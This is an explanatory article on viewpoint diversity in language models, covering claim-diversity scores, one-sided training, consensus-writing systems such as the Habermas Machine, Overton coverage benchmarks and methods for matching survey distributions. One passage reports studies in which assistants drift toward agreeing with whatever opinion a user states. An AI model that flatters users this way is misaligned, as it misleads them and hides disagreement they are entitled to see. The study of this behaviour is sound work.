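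Wright and colleagues chose 155 topics, from nuclear weapons and racism to K-pop, and gave each model 200 differently worded prompts about each one. Another model broke the 1.7 million replies into about 70 million factual claims, and a program grouped claims with the same meaning. The diversity score is the exponential of the entropy of these groups, which can be read as an effective number of claims. A model that makes three claims equally often scores 3, while one that makes one claim 90% of the time and two others 5% each scores about 1.5. For the comparison with search, the researchers scored the claims on up to 40 web pages that Google returned for each topic.

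Every model scored lower than search, and larger models scored lower than smaller ones. Medium-sized models had an estimated score of about 910, while small models scored 219 points higher and large models 186 points lower. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorize more and therefore repeat the same facts. Giving models passages from web pages raised their scores by about 657 points, from about 940.

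Diversity also increased with newer releases in every model family except Qwen, with the largest gains in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. Wright and colleagues compared finished models released between 2022 and 2025, while Karouzos and colleagues found losses in diversity when they compared stages in the training of one model. Both findings can be true because a newer assistant can be more varied than an older one and still less varied than its own base model.

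The scores also do not conflict with the results of Jiang and colleagues, who repeated the same request. Wright and colleagues pooled claims from 200 different prompts, so their scores combine diversity within replies and between them. A model that started including more facts in each reply could score higher on this measure even if its answers to any one prompt remained nearly identical.

The web comparison is a limited guide to what people learn, because few people read 40 pages on a topic or put 200 prompts to a chatbot. It also covers factual claims rather than stances, so a low score does not show that a model favors one side of a dispute. GPT-5 is also no longer a current model. However, in the more recent *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) found that frontier models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones.

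Wright and colleagues compared models' claims about country-specific topics with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five of the eight countries, and the local-language articles significantly more for none. All the prompts were in English, so the result may not hold for people who ask in their own language.

### Training a model to take one side

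A narrow default matters less if a model can still answer from another perspective when asked. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training on one side of a dispute damages that ability. They deliberately made the training one-sided, and say it is not meant to describe deployed models, whose post-training usually combines many aims and values. The experiments show what one-sided training can do, but not how much of it current assistants have undergone.

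The questions concerned everyday decisions that depend on cultural values, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each had two possible answers, one for each side of a value dimension such as individual choice against loyalty to the group. For each of six dimensions, Dierking and colleagues trained one copy of a model toward each side, then tested it on new questions. They measured three things:

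- **Default:** how often the model chooses the trained side when the prompt names no perspective.
- **Steerability:** how often it chooses the matching answer when told to answer from a particular side.
- **Recognition:** how often it can identify which answer fits a description of one side, without having to adopt that side.

A question counts toward steerability or recognition only if the model succeeds for both sides. A model that always picks the trained side therefore scores zero, although half its choices are correct. The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1 after training on example answers and after a later repair.

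| | Before | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The default starts at 50% because the average includes copies trained in each direction. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 showed the same pattern. Preference training also shifted the default and made the models harder to steer.

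The recognition test distinguishes a model that can't tell which answer the other side would give from one that can tell but won't give it. Most failures were of the "can't" kind. Dierking and colleagues therefore trained the damaged models on recognition questions alone, which restored steerability while the default stayed mostly in place. A developer could apparently give a model a strong default and still let users override it. (They also propose a way to control the default itself, which a later section covers.)

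This does not prove that losing recognition caused the loss of steerability. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the recovery may reflect practice on a closely related task. A second experiment, using political survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans had opposite majorities, gives another reason for caution. One-sided training lowered steerability from 46% to 31% even though recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66% and left the default at 90%.

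The damage was also smaller when Llama 3.1 answered in its own words. Another model rated these replies from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 fully supports the requested side. When the prompt asked for the side that training had opposed, the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12. The same models could still argue for that side, even though they almost never chose its answer from a list. Multiple-choice tests may therefore exaggerate the damage to an assistant that mostly writes free text.

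Dierking and colleagues also tried RLHF with divided preferences by reversing the preferred answer on a random share of the training questions. With the weakest KL penalty, the default reached 92% when all the labels favored one side, 93% when three-quarters did, and 70% when 55% did. The formula in the previous section predicts almost complete collapse even at 55%, but it assumes an accurate reward model. The reward models trained on these nearly even labels gave the two sides almost equal scores and often preferred the minority's answer, so the language model had a weaker and less consistent signal to amplify.

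These results are compatible with the shift to "both" in Llama 2 Chat. Its post-training evidently favored replies that explain two sides, whereas Dierking and colleagues rewarded replies that explain only one. But Lake and colleagues did not test whether Llama 2 Chat could still argue for a single side on request, and a model that presents both sides by default may have lost some of that ability. Dierking and colleagues cite earlier research in which released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models across a broad range of tasks.

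## Building one answer that holds several views

Llama 2 Chat began presenting both sides after post-training, but developers can also aim for such replies directly. Some systems write a consensus answer based on common ground. Others write an Overton answer, which developers can score by how many of the views it covers.

### Statements that a whole group can accept

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built a system that writes common-ground statements for small groups. They recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom, divided them into 746 groups, and asked about policies such as whether to lower speed limits. The system works in four steps:

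1. Each member of the group writes a short opinion.
2. A language model reads the question and the opinions, and drafts 16 statements.
3. A reward model reads one member's opinion at a time and predicts how strongly that person would agree with each draft.
4. The program combines these predictions into one score per draft, and the group sees the draft with the highest score.

Unlike the reward model in ordinary preference training, this one gives a separate score for each person, so the developer has to choose how to combine them. Bakker and colleagues used a family of formulas from welfare economics:

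W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) ÷ n]^(1/(1−α))

Here u is a person's predicted agreement, n is the number of people, and α sets how much inequality counts against a draft. At α = 0, W is the plain average. At α = 1, a separate formula multiplies the scores. As α grows, W approaches the score of the person who agrees least. Suppose the program has two drafts and predicts agreement on a scale from 1 to 7.

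| Predicted agreement of five people | Average (α = 0) | α = 2 | Lowest score (α = ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7, 2 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |

The average favors the draft that four people love and one dislikes, while the other two formulas favor the draft that everyone likes moderately. But in the experiments, the choice of formula made no reliable difference to the average or lowest rating.

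The main version of the system used the average. Participants preferred its statements to those the same language model produced from a prompt alone more than 70% of the time. They also preferred its best statement to the best opinion from another member of their group 65% of the time, although nobody had written those opinions to win agreement. About half the groups were divided at the start, and in 41% of those groups at least one of the system's statements won at least mild agreement from everyone.

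Some statements drew on only three or four of a group's five opinions. The people whose opinions were left out agreed with these statements about half a point less on the seven-point scale, but rated the statements' quality about the same. A statement that suits one group may therefore suit outsiders less well.

A compromise can include some of a person's reasons but leave out their conclusion, as happened with the speed limit question. Two people in one group thought most limits were fine, while the third wanted lower limits because of pollution, fuel use and deaths. The system produced a statement that the current limits were appropriate, along with proposals to enforce them more strictly near schools and to teach people how fast driving affects fuel use and pollution.

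### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) described a successor from Google DeepMind called the Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

The new system turns each person's predicted scores into a ranking of the drafts, then picks a winner with a ranked-choice voting rule. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay by Tessler and others, explains that the change was made because averaging scores treats different people's strength of feeling as comparable and rewards people who exaggerate. The voting rule also prevents nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote. Members then critique the winning statement, and the system drafts and selects a revised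 version.

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. In one of them, 75 groups each had a member who acted as mediator. These mediators were not professionals, but they could earn a bonus for writing the statement their group liked best. The groups preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but participants still agreed with them more after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length.

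Critiques improved the statements. In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. People might favor whatever they see last, so another experiment compared revised statements that used the critiques with new statements that ignored them. The groups ranked the revised statements higher.

Participants also changed their opinions. In the first set of groups, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not rise when participants only read and rated one another's opinions. In an exploratory analysis, opinions moved similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than the AI. In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from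 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit did not change.

To test whether the statements ignored minorities, Tessler and colleagues used text embeddings to place each opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave the minority position a weight of 0.29, so they sat at about the group's average on this line. After the critiques, the minority's weight rose to 0.36. But this measure cannot distinguish a hedged answer from an Overton answer, because a lukewarm statement and one that fairly describes both camps would both land near the middle. Outside raters found the machine's statements no more likely than the mediators' to include the minority view.

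Participants may endorse a statement without agreeing with it. Tessler and colleagues suggest that some did so because they saw the statement as the fair result of a discussion that had left people divided. If so, high endorsement is stronger evidence that people felt well represented than that they agreed.

Political theorists have objected to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation organized around consensus, and that optimizing for it may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views together. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the machine gives humans a secondary role. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which participants were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they were skeptical of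 AI.

The later essay also warns that seeking endorsement from thousands of people could produce short, bland statements. It suggests splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables in clusters of ten. People could inspect the statement at every level. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants must still read, write and come back, and proposes letting AI representatives deliberate for them.

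An ordinary chatbot has none of these inputs. When one person asks it about immigration, no group is there to write opinions, rank drafts or object to the result. The chatbot would have to guess what absent people think, and nobody could correct it before it replied.

### Why a chosen set can tell people more

Someone who wants to know the possibilities learns little from an average and may learn little from random draws. *From Posterior Sampling to Meaningful Diversity in Image Restoration* (2023) makes this point about programs that fill in missing regions or enlarge small pictures. Samples from such a program's approximate posterior tend to look alike. The paper proposes showing a few plausible restorations that differ in meaningful ways. A program can select them from a larger pool of samples or generate them to be different from the start.

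The arithmetic is similar for opinions. Suppose 80% of people hold one view, 15% another and 5% a third. Three random draws all give the same view 52% of the time and include all three views less than 4% of the time. It would take 59 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing the rarest view. Even with opinions divided as evenly as in Gallup's 2026 immigration poll, three random draws would include "more", "less" and "present level" only 19% of the time, while three answers chosen to differ would include them every time.

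Someone who sees three restorations side by side, or three opinions in a row, cannot tell the one with an 80% share from the one with a 5% share unless the reply gives the percentages.

### Measuring how many views a reply covers

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the idea of an Overton answer into a score. For a question x with a set of reasonable views W(x), the coverage of a reply is

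coverage = (number of views in W(x) that the reply represents) ÷ (number of views in W(x))

A model's score is its average coverage over all the questions. A second version of the score weights each view by the share of people who hold it.

To find the views, the researchers recruited 1,208 people chosen to resemble the US population and gave each of them three of 60 questions. Fifteen were political, and 45 concerned values and everyday life. Participants wrote their own opinion, voted on other people's statements, and rated how well replies from eight models represented their perspective. A program grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one view. A reply covered a view if that group's average rating was at least 4 ("mostly represented") out of 5.

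On gun control, the program found six groups. The reply from OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, one that wanted stricter laws (61% of participants) and one with a mixed position (5%). Its coverage was 2/6, or 0.33, and its weighted coverage was 0.66. The other seven models covered none of the six. The table shows scores over all 60 questions, adjusted for differences in difficulty.

| Model | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
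|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.519 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.429 |

Most of the differences between models are too small to be reliable. A reply that satisfied only the largest group on every question would score 0.524 on weighted coverage, and only DeepSeek V3 did better. If a view counts as covered when any of the eight models covered it, the unweighted score rises to 0.687, so about a third of the views were missing from every model's reply.

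These scores may be low partly because of how they are measured. Someone whose opinion takes up one paragraph in five could fairly say that the reply only partly represents it, so a balanced reply may score below 4 with every group. The groups are also small. Each question had about 60 participants, but the program divided those who answered the question on firing government workers into 19 groups. On diversity programs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered only one view, held by 1.7% of participants, or about one person.

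Because human ratings are expensive, Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict them for the political questions. They report a correlation of 0.88 between the human and automated rankings. But they replaced the human ratings for only one model at a time and kept those for the other seven, which makes a high correlation likely. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking, mainly because Gemini 2.5 Pro put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first and people put it seventh. The scores for three newer models (0.348 for Grok 4, 0.327 for GPT-5.1 and 0.188 for Gemini 3 Pro) therefore need caution, because they all come from the automated judge.

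Coverage also differs from neutrality. A reply can seem neutral because it takes a vague middle position that leaves most views out. Among seven models that people had also rated for political slant, those with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). With so few models, a pattern this weak could easily be chance.

### Training a model to cover more views

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded models directly for coverage. They started from a dataset of social situations, each with a list of perspectives that an AI model had written and people had reviewed, and removed near-duplicates. The language model first learned from examples to write a list of perspectives followed by a summary. It then practiced with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method mentioned earlier, for a reward with three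 parts:

- up to 1.5 points for coverage, the share of the reference perspectives that appear in the model's list;
- up to 0.3 points for uniqueness, the share of the model's perspectives that are distinct from one another;
- up to 0.2 points for following the format.

A second program measures coverage by comparing the meanings of sentences. It pairs a perspective from the model with one from the reference list only if each is the other's closest match, then removes both from the comparison. Without this rule, several perspectives could match the same reference. Training a small model without the rule lowered its average score on questions with five reference perspectives from 54.6 to 39.4.

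The table compares a trained model with three systems that did not have this training. The first column is a program's estimate, out of 100, of how fully replies to new examples from the same dataset express the reference perspectives. The second shows the scores an AI judge gave on an adjusted version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark. A later passage covers Modular Pluralism, which combines several specialized models.

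| System | Same dataset | Overton benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B after training, not asked | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |

Training clearly helped Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on both tests. Its lead over the much larger GPT-5.4 disappeared on questions outside the dataset, so part of that lead probably came from learning how the dataset's perspectives are worded. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset may favor the values of majority groups.

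Unexpectedly, the reward for uniqueness kept the length of replies stable. When Fu and colleagues removed it, coverage stayed about the same but replies kept getting longer, because each extra perspective was another chance to match a reference. But giving uniqueness as much weight as coverage lowered the small model's score on the five-perspective questions from 54.6 to 43.7.

### False balance and what coverage leaves out

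Counting views rewards a reply for including a position, whatever the evidence for it. Most of the 60 benchmark questions concern values, but some are about whether aliens exist or which conspiracy theory is likely to be true. A reply could score higher on such questions by presenting a baseless belief in a way that pleases the people who hold it. Even on questions about values, the unweighted score can give very small groups a lot of influence. On gay conversion, three models covered two of 13 groups and scored only 0.15, although those two groups contained 82% of the participants.

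Someone therefore has to decide which views belong in the set. Sorensen and colleagues consider leaving this to experts, but note that it may be hard to do at scale. Wu and Bodhwani add that a diverse reply can still contain views that nobody in the relevant population supports, so a test of coverage also has to check that people actually hold each view. When a question mixes facts and values, a reply can treat them separately. On immigration and jobs, for example, it could state what economists have found and how certain those findings are, and list several views only on how much the findings should count against other concerns.

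An Overton answer can also be accurate but unhelpful. Someone deciding how to vote on an immigration measure may already know that some people want less immigration and others want more. They need to know which facts and priorities each view depends on, and which of those apply to the measure. Listing more views does not provide this and makes the answer take longer to read. The benchmarks discussed here measure whether people feel represented or whether certain perspectives appear, not whether readers make better decisions.

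In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka argue that coverage doesn't account for assistants' tendency to agree with users who state an opinion. If one user writes that immigration should fall, another writes that it should rise, and the model agrees with both, its replies taken together contain both views, but neither user meets any disagreement. Vishwarupe and colleagues want models to practice scoping, signaling and repair in conversation. Scoping means marking the limits of any view the model expresses. Signaling means pointing out when a user's view conflicts with other reasonable views or with the evidence. Repair means changing position when the user offers a new argument or fact, and holding it when the user only insists.

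They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 198 cases and GPT-4o on 100. Both models often shifted toward agreement and rarely gave principled reasons for changing position. They call the experiment a small illustration and concede that people may dispute what counts as a principled reason. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) supports part of the argument with a different method. It compared models' replies with the range of claims in real online discussions, and found that the replies covered less of that range once the user had revealed a belief. A benchmark that uses only neutral questions will therefore tend to overstate how many views people see in practice.

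### What developers ask of their models

In their written policies, developers mostly ask for something close to an Overton answer on contested questions, except on settled facts. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI told models to describe the significant views fairly and give each attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. On moral questions, OpenAI generally wanted models to give context without taking a stance, except where something was clearly wrong. OpenAI reorganized the document in October 2026.

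Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral wording and, by default, not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. It should also be able to make the best case for a position in terms its supporters would recognize. The constitution rules out false balance, so Claude should state clear evidence plainly even when some people will not like it.

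Poole-Dayan and colleagues report that Meta's stated aim was for Llama 4 to "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue". But Llama 4 Maverick scored slightly lower for coverage than the older Llama 3.3, though the difference is within the margin of error.

A test based on a policy can also measure something other than coverage. Anthropic's 2025 even-handedness test gives a model pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as essays for and against a public policy, and checks whether the model helps equally well with both. A model can do well by writing two good one-sided essays. That is evidence of fairness between users, but it doesn't show that a user who asks an open question will see more than one view.

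## Making a model's samples match a population

A developer can aim for distributional pluralism, where a model's replies to a question express different views in the same proportions as a population holds them, instead of fitting several views into one reply. This requires a target distribution, a measure of how far the model is from it, and a method for reducing that distance.

### Whose views, and from when

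Most researchers use survey results as the reference distribution that the model's samples should match. Every survey covers a certain group at a certain date, so the choice of survey determines whose views the model will express. Opinion can also change quickly, as it did on immigration between Gallup's 2024 and 2026 polls.

Survey shares are estimates. For a share near 50%, a random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points either way, while a sample of 60 has a margin of about 13. Small samples are hard to avoid when researchers want to match many groups separately. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) sorts survey respondents by characteristics such as age, sex, region and education, and includes any group with at least 60 answers to a question. It also uses unweighted answers, whereas pollsters usually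 give extra weight to the kinds of people who seldom respond. The model is therefore matched to the people who answered, who may differ from the population.

### Measuring the distance

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) gives an example in which the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, asked what priority the federal government should give to increasing spending on education. The table shows the answers, rounded to whole percentages, next to an invented model's.

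| | Top priority | Important, not top | Lower priority | Should not be done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 54% | 34% | 8% | 4% |
| Model | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The Wasserstein distance is the least total movement that turns one row into the other, where moving all the answers by one step counts as 1. (The version used earlier for images squares each move, but this one does not.) Here 24% of the model's answers must move one step, 8% two steps and 4% three steps, so the distance is 0.24 + 0.16 + 0.12 = 0.52. When the options are equally spaced, there is a shortcut:

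W = Σ |F_M(k) − F_H(k)|

where F_M(k) is the share of the model's answers at option k or any option before it, and F_H(k) is the same for people. The differences are 0.36, 0.12 and 0.04, which also add up to 0.52.

A simpler measure, total variation distance, is the share of answers that would have to change, 0.36 in this case. It doesn't account for how far each answer has to move. If a model wrongly shifted 10% of its answers from "top priority" to "should not be done", the total variation distance would be 0.10, the same as if it had shifted them to "important, not top". The Wasserstein distance would be 0.30 for the first shift and 0.10 for the second. But the Wasserstein distance can only be calculated if the answers have an order and a spacing, so it doesn't suit questions such as "Name something people read".

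Leaving out people with no opinion, the distance between Gallup's 2024 and 2026 results on immigration is 0.43. A model that matched the 2024 results perfectly would be almost as far from the 2026 results as the invented model is from Pew's respondents.

### Training on answer shares

The most direct method is to train the model on the shares themselves. The usual loss for this is cross-entropy:

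−Σ p_k × ln q_k

where p_k is the share of people who give answer k and q_k is the model's probability of giving it. This equals the entropy of the people's answers, which the model can't change, plus the KL divergence of the people's distribution from the model's, so the loss is lowest when the model matches the shares. The table compares three possible models on the education question.

| Model's answers | Cross-entropy | Chance of agreeing with a random respondent |
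|---|---|---|
| Same shares as respondents | 1.03 | 42% |
| 25% for each option | 1.39 | 25% |
| 97% "top priority", 1% for each other option | 2.13 | 53% |

The third model agrees with a random respondent most often, but it has the highest cross-entropy because it gives almost no probability to answers that 46% of people gave. Developers also use cross-entropy as the loss when they train a model on example replies. If each question comes with one approved reply, the model with the lowest loss always gives that reply. The lowest-loss model reproduces the survey shares when the training data contain those shares or many respondents' individual answers.

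Jo trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small chat model, on the shares for 70% of about 1,500 Pew questions. For comparison, Jo also tried changing only the temperature.

| Method | Mean Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|
| Original model, all questions | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Trained model, training questions | 0.12 |
| Trained model, unseen questions | 0.13 |

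Adjusting the temperature cannot change how a model's answers rank from most to least common. Choosing the best temperature for each question also requires knowing the true shares in advance, whereas the trained model came nearly as close to them on questions it had not seen. Some of those questions may have closely resembled training questions, because Jo split the dataset at random. In a stricter test, the model was trained on one topic and tested on others. Training brought its answers closer to the true shares in all but one combination of topics, and helped most when the topics were related, such as politics and trust in institutions.

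The training changed the model's multiple-choice answers but apparently not its free-text replies. Jo drew 100 free-text replies to each of eight prompts, including questions about the death penalty and universal healthcare, and saw no clear difference from the original model's replies. A model can therefore match a population on multiple-choice questions and still give everyone much the same answer in conversation. The training also lowered the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

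Jo trained another copy on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, where 100 people each give a short answer in their own words. The total variation distance on unseen questions fell from about 0.74 to 0.67, a much weaker match than on the Pew questions. The model's general knowledge improved this time, but it broke off about a third of its short stories early and told jokes without punchlines, because it had learned to stop after a few words. Training a model to match answers in one format can damage its replies in another, at least in a model this small.

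### Samples that agree too often or too rarely

Skobelev and colleagues measure how varied a model's answers are. They take the chance that two of its independent answers match, which is the sum of the squared probabilities, and divide it by the chance that two people's answers match. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are too alike, and a ratio below 1 means they are too varied. On the education question, two random respondents' answers match 42% of the time. Two answers from the model that says "top priority" 90% of the time match 82% of the time, for a ratio of 2.0. A model that chooses each option 25% of the time has a ratio of 0.6.

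A model can have a ratio of 1 without matching the population. A model that reversed the shares, answering "should not be done" 54% of the time and "top priority" 4%, would have a ratio of 1, but its Wasserstein distance from the respondents would be 1.76.

The implication does hold in the other direction. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits how much the probability of any event can differ between two distributions to the square root of half their KL divergence. Two independent draws have twice the divergence of one, so for the event that two draws coincide,

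|C_H − C_M| ≤ √(½ × 2 × KL) = √KL

where C_H and C_M are the chances for people and for the model, and KL is the part of the cross-entropy that training can remove. As training brings this part close to zero, the model's variety has to approach the human level.

A model trained on few answers can give samples that are too alike or too varied. Learning chance patterns in those answers tends to make its samples too alike. The chance that two samples match is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible answers, and random errors around the right probabilities raise that sum on average. But the samples can be too varied if the model started with its probability spread too evenly and training has not yet corrected this.

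Skobelev and colleagues trained four chat models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on individual answers to the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Before training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started closest to 1, but a small amount of training made its answers more alike, with a ratio of 2.22 on the General Social Survey. With more than about 3,000 training examples, every model's median ratio was within 10% of 1 on every survey. The gain also held in comparisons with respondents whose answers were not used in training.

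The same test on computer programs used a score for how similar two programs' structures are. Before training on human solutions, two of the models wrote more varied solutions than human programmers did, and two wrote less varied ones. The training brought all four closer to the human level, so low variety is not inevitable in a language model.

### Learning to match new distributions

Training on one survey teaches a model about one population. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) try to teach the general skill of matching whatever distribution the prompt describes. They collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including survey answers, ratings, poems and random numbers. Each training sequence describes a source, such as one person's answers to a questionnaire, and then lists items from it in random order. The model learns to predict each item. It has only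 the description to help it predict the first item, so its best strategy is to spread its probability over everything that might come. For later items, it can use the earlier ones to narrow the range.

They trained three models, with 8, 12 and 14 billion parameters, and tested them on sources left out of training. In one test, the models predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 12B. The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to people's real answers, calculated from the reported loss.

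| Version of Gemma 3 12B | Correct predictions | Probability given to the real answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.1% | 22% |
| Google's assistant | 40.4% | 1.7% |
| Spectrum Tuning | 42.6% | 26% |

The assistant's first guess was right almost as often as the others', but it put so much probability on that guess that the real answer got almost none when the guess was wrong. Spectrum Tuning corrected this overconfidence without making the guesses much better. It gave the real answers more probability than the base models did in 14 of 15 comparisons on multiple-choice tasks and tied in the other. Accuracy stayed the same in ten comparisons, improved in three and fell in two. Sorensen and colleagues also report that it often matched distributions in the left-out datasets better than the base models did.

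### Keeping disagreement in the ratings

Before preference training, developers often reduce several people's ratings of a reply to one label, which discards any disagreement. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested alternatives with ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. The participants used a five-point scale to rate the toxicity and four other qualities of 1,761 replies to prompts about gender. They disagreed on 85% of the replies. The researchers then trained seven models to be less toxic, handling the disagreement in five ways.

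| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. The amount of training data could explain part of the difference, since keeping every rating provides more data and keeping only unanimous ratings leaves very little. It probably does not explain all of the difference, because using the average rating did nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though it gives only one label per reply, as majority voting does.

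The success of averaging makes the result less clear as evidence for pluralism. An average hides how people split, but unlike a majority vote, it shifts when a minority objects strongly. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against majority labels than for preserving every view. It also used GPT-4o mini to score the toxicity of the models' replies and did not measure how well they matched the raters' range of opinion.

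### Preference matching

Even if the ratings preserve disagreement, ordinary preference training can still turn a 51% majority into nearly 100% of the replies. Xiao and colleagues looked for a training objective whose best solution keeps the 51%. In their method, preference matching, the target for each reply y is

p*(y) = exp(r(y)) ÷ Z

where r(y) is the reply's score and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With only two replies, these are the shares of raters who prefer each one under the Bradley-Terry model.

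They start from an objective with an unknown bonus R that depends on the reply's probability:

Σ p(y) × [r(y) + R(p(y))]

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one reply to another cannot raise the total. This requires r + R(p) + p × R′(p) to have the same value for every reply. At the target, r equals ln p plus a constant, so

R(p) + p × R′(p) = −ln p + constant

The left side is the derivative of p × R(p). Integrating both sides and dividing by p gives

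R(p) = −ln p + C₁ + C₂/p

The last two terms do not affect the solution, because their average over all replies does not depend on the model's probabilities. The remaining bonus, −ln p, is larger for rarer replies, and its average is the model's entropy. The average score plus the entropy equals ln Z minus the KL divergence of p from p*, so it is highest when p equals p*, which confirms the solution.

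Preference matching removes the part of the standard KL penalty that pulls the model toward the starting model, and gives the remaining entropy term a weight of exactly 1. In the earlier example, 60% of raters prefer B but the starting model gives it only 10% of the time. Preference matching raises B to 60%, compared with 14% under the standard penalty with β = 1.

With more than two replies, the target can differ from the shares of people who like each reply best. In the earlier example, only 20% of raters liked the noncommittal reply best, but it beat each of the other two by 60% to 40%. The scores that fit these comparisons give the noncommittal reply a target share of 43%, and A and B about 29% each. A model trained perfectly on this target would hedge more than twice as often as people wanted.

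Another difficulty is that almost all possible strings of words are nonsense. If each nonsense string scored 20 points below a sensible reply, its target probability would be about two billionths that of the sensible reply. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token strings, so nonsense could still have more total probability than the sensible replies. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, applying the method directly made a small model, OPT-1.3B, write unnatural text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step, was over 2,300, compared with about 7 after standard training.

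To fix this, they subtract a large penalty from the score of any reply that does not resemble natural language. Among replies that do, the best solution still follows the target. This brought the trained models closer to the target than standard training did. The KL divergence from the target was 1.57 instead of 2.23 for Llama-2-7B, and 0.68 instead of 1.16 for OPT-1.3B. But the target came from a reward model's scores, so these results measure agreement with the reward model and only indirectly with people.

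### Setting the share of each perspective

Like MARA, preference matching can give a view with many acceptable wordings more than its share. Dierking and colleagues avoid this with stance-distribution matching, which lets the developer set a target share q(s) for each perspective s. Training then maximizes

average score − β × KL(model, starting model) − w × KL(model's perspective shares, q)

where w is the weight on the target. The last term depends only on how often each perspective appears, however people word it.

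The best solution provably multiplies the probability of every reply within a perspective by the same factor. Suppose ordinary preference training produces one reply in favor of cutting immigration 60% of the time and another 30% of the time. If the new objective lowers the total for that perspective from 90% to 30%, the two replies end up at 20% and 10%, so the one that raters preferred is still twice as common. The ratio stays the same because the KL divergence from the ordinary solution splits into a difference in perspective shares and differences within each perspective. The target restricts only the shares, so changing the ratios within a perspective would increase the divergence without helping to meet the target.

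A second theorem gives the shares themselves:

share of s ∝ (share under ordinary training)^(1−a) × q(s)^a, with a = w ÷ (w + β)

If w is zero, the shares don't change, and as w grows they approach the target. In the 51/49 example with β = 0.01, an even target with w = 1 lowers the majority view's share from 98% to 51%. If β falls toward zero while w stays fixed, every perspective with a positive target keeps some share, although a large gap in scores can make that share very small.

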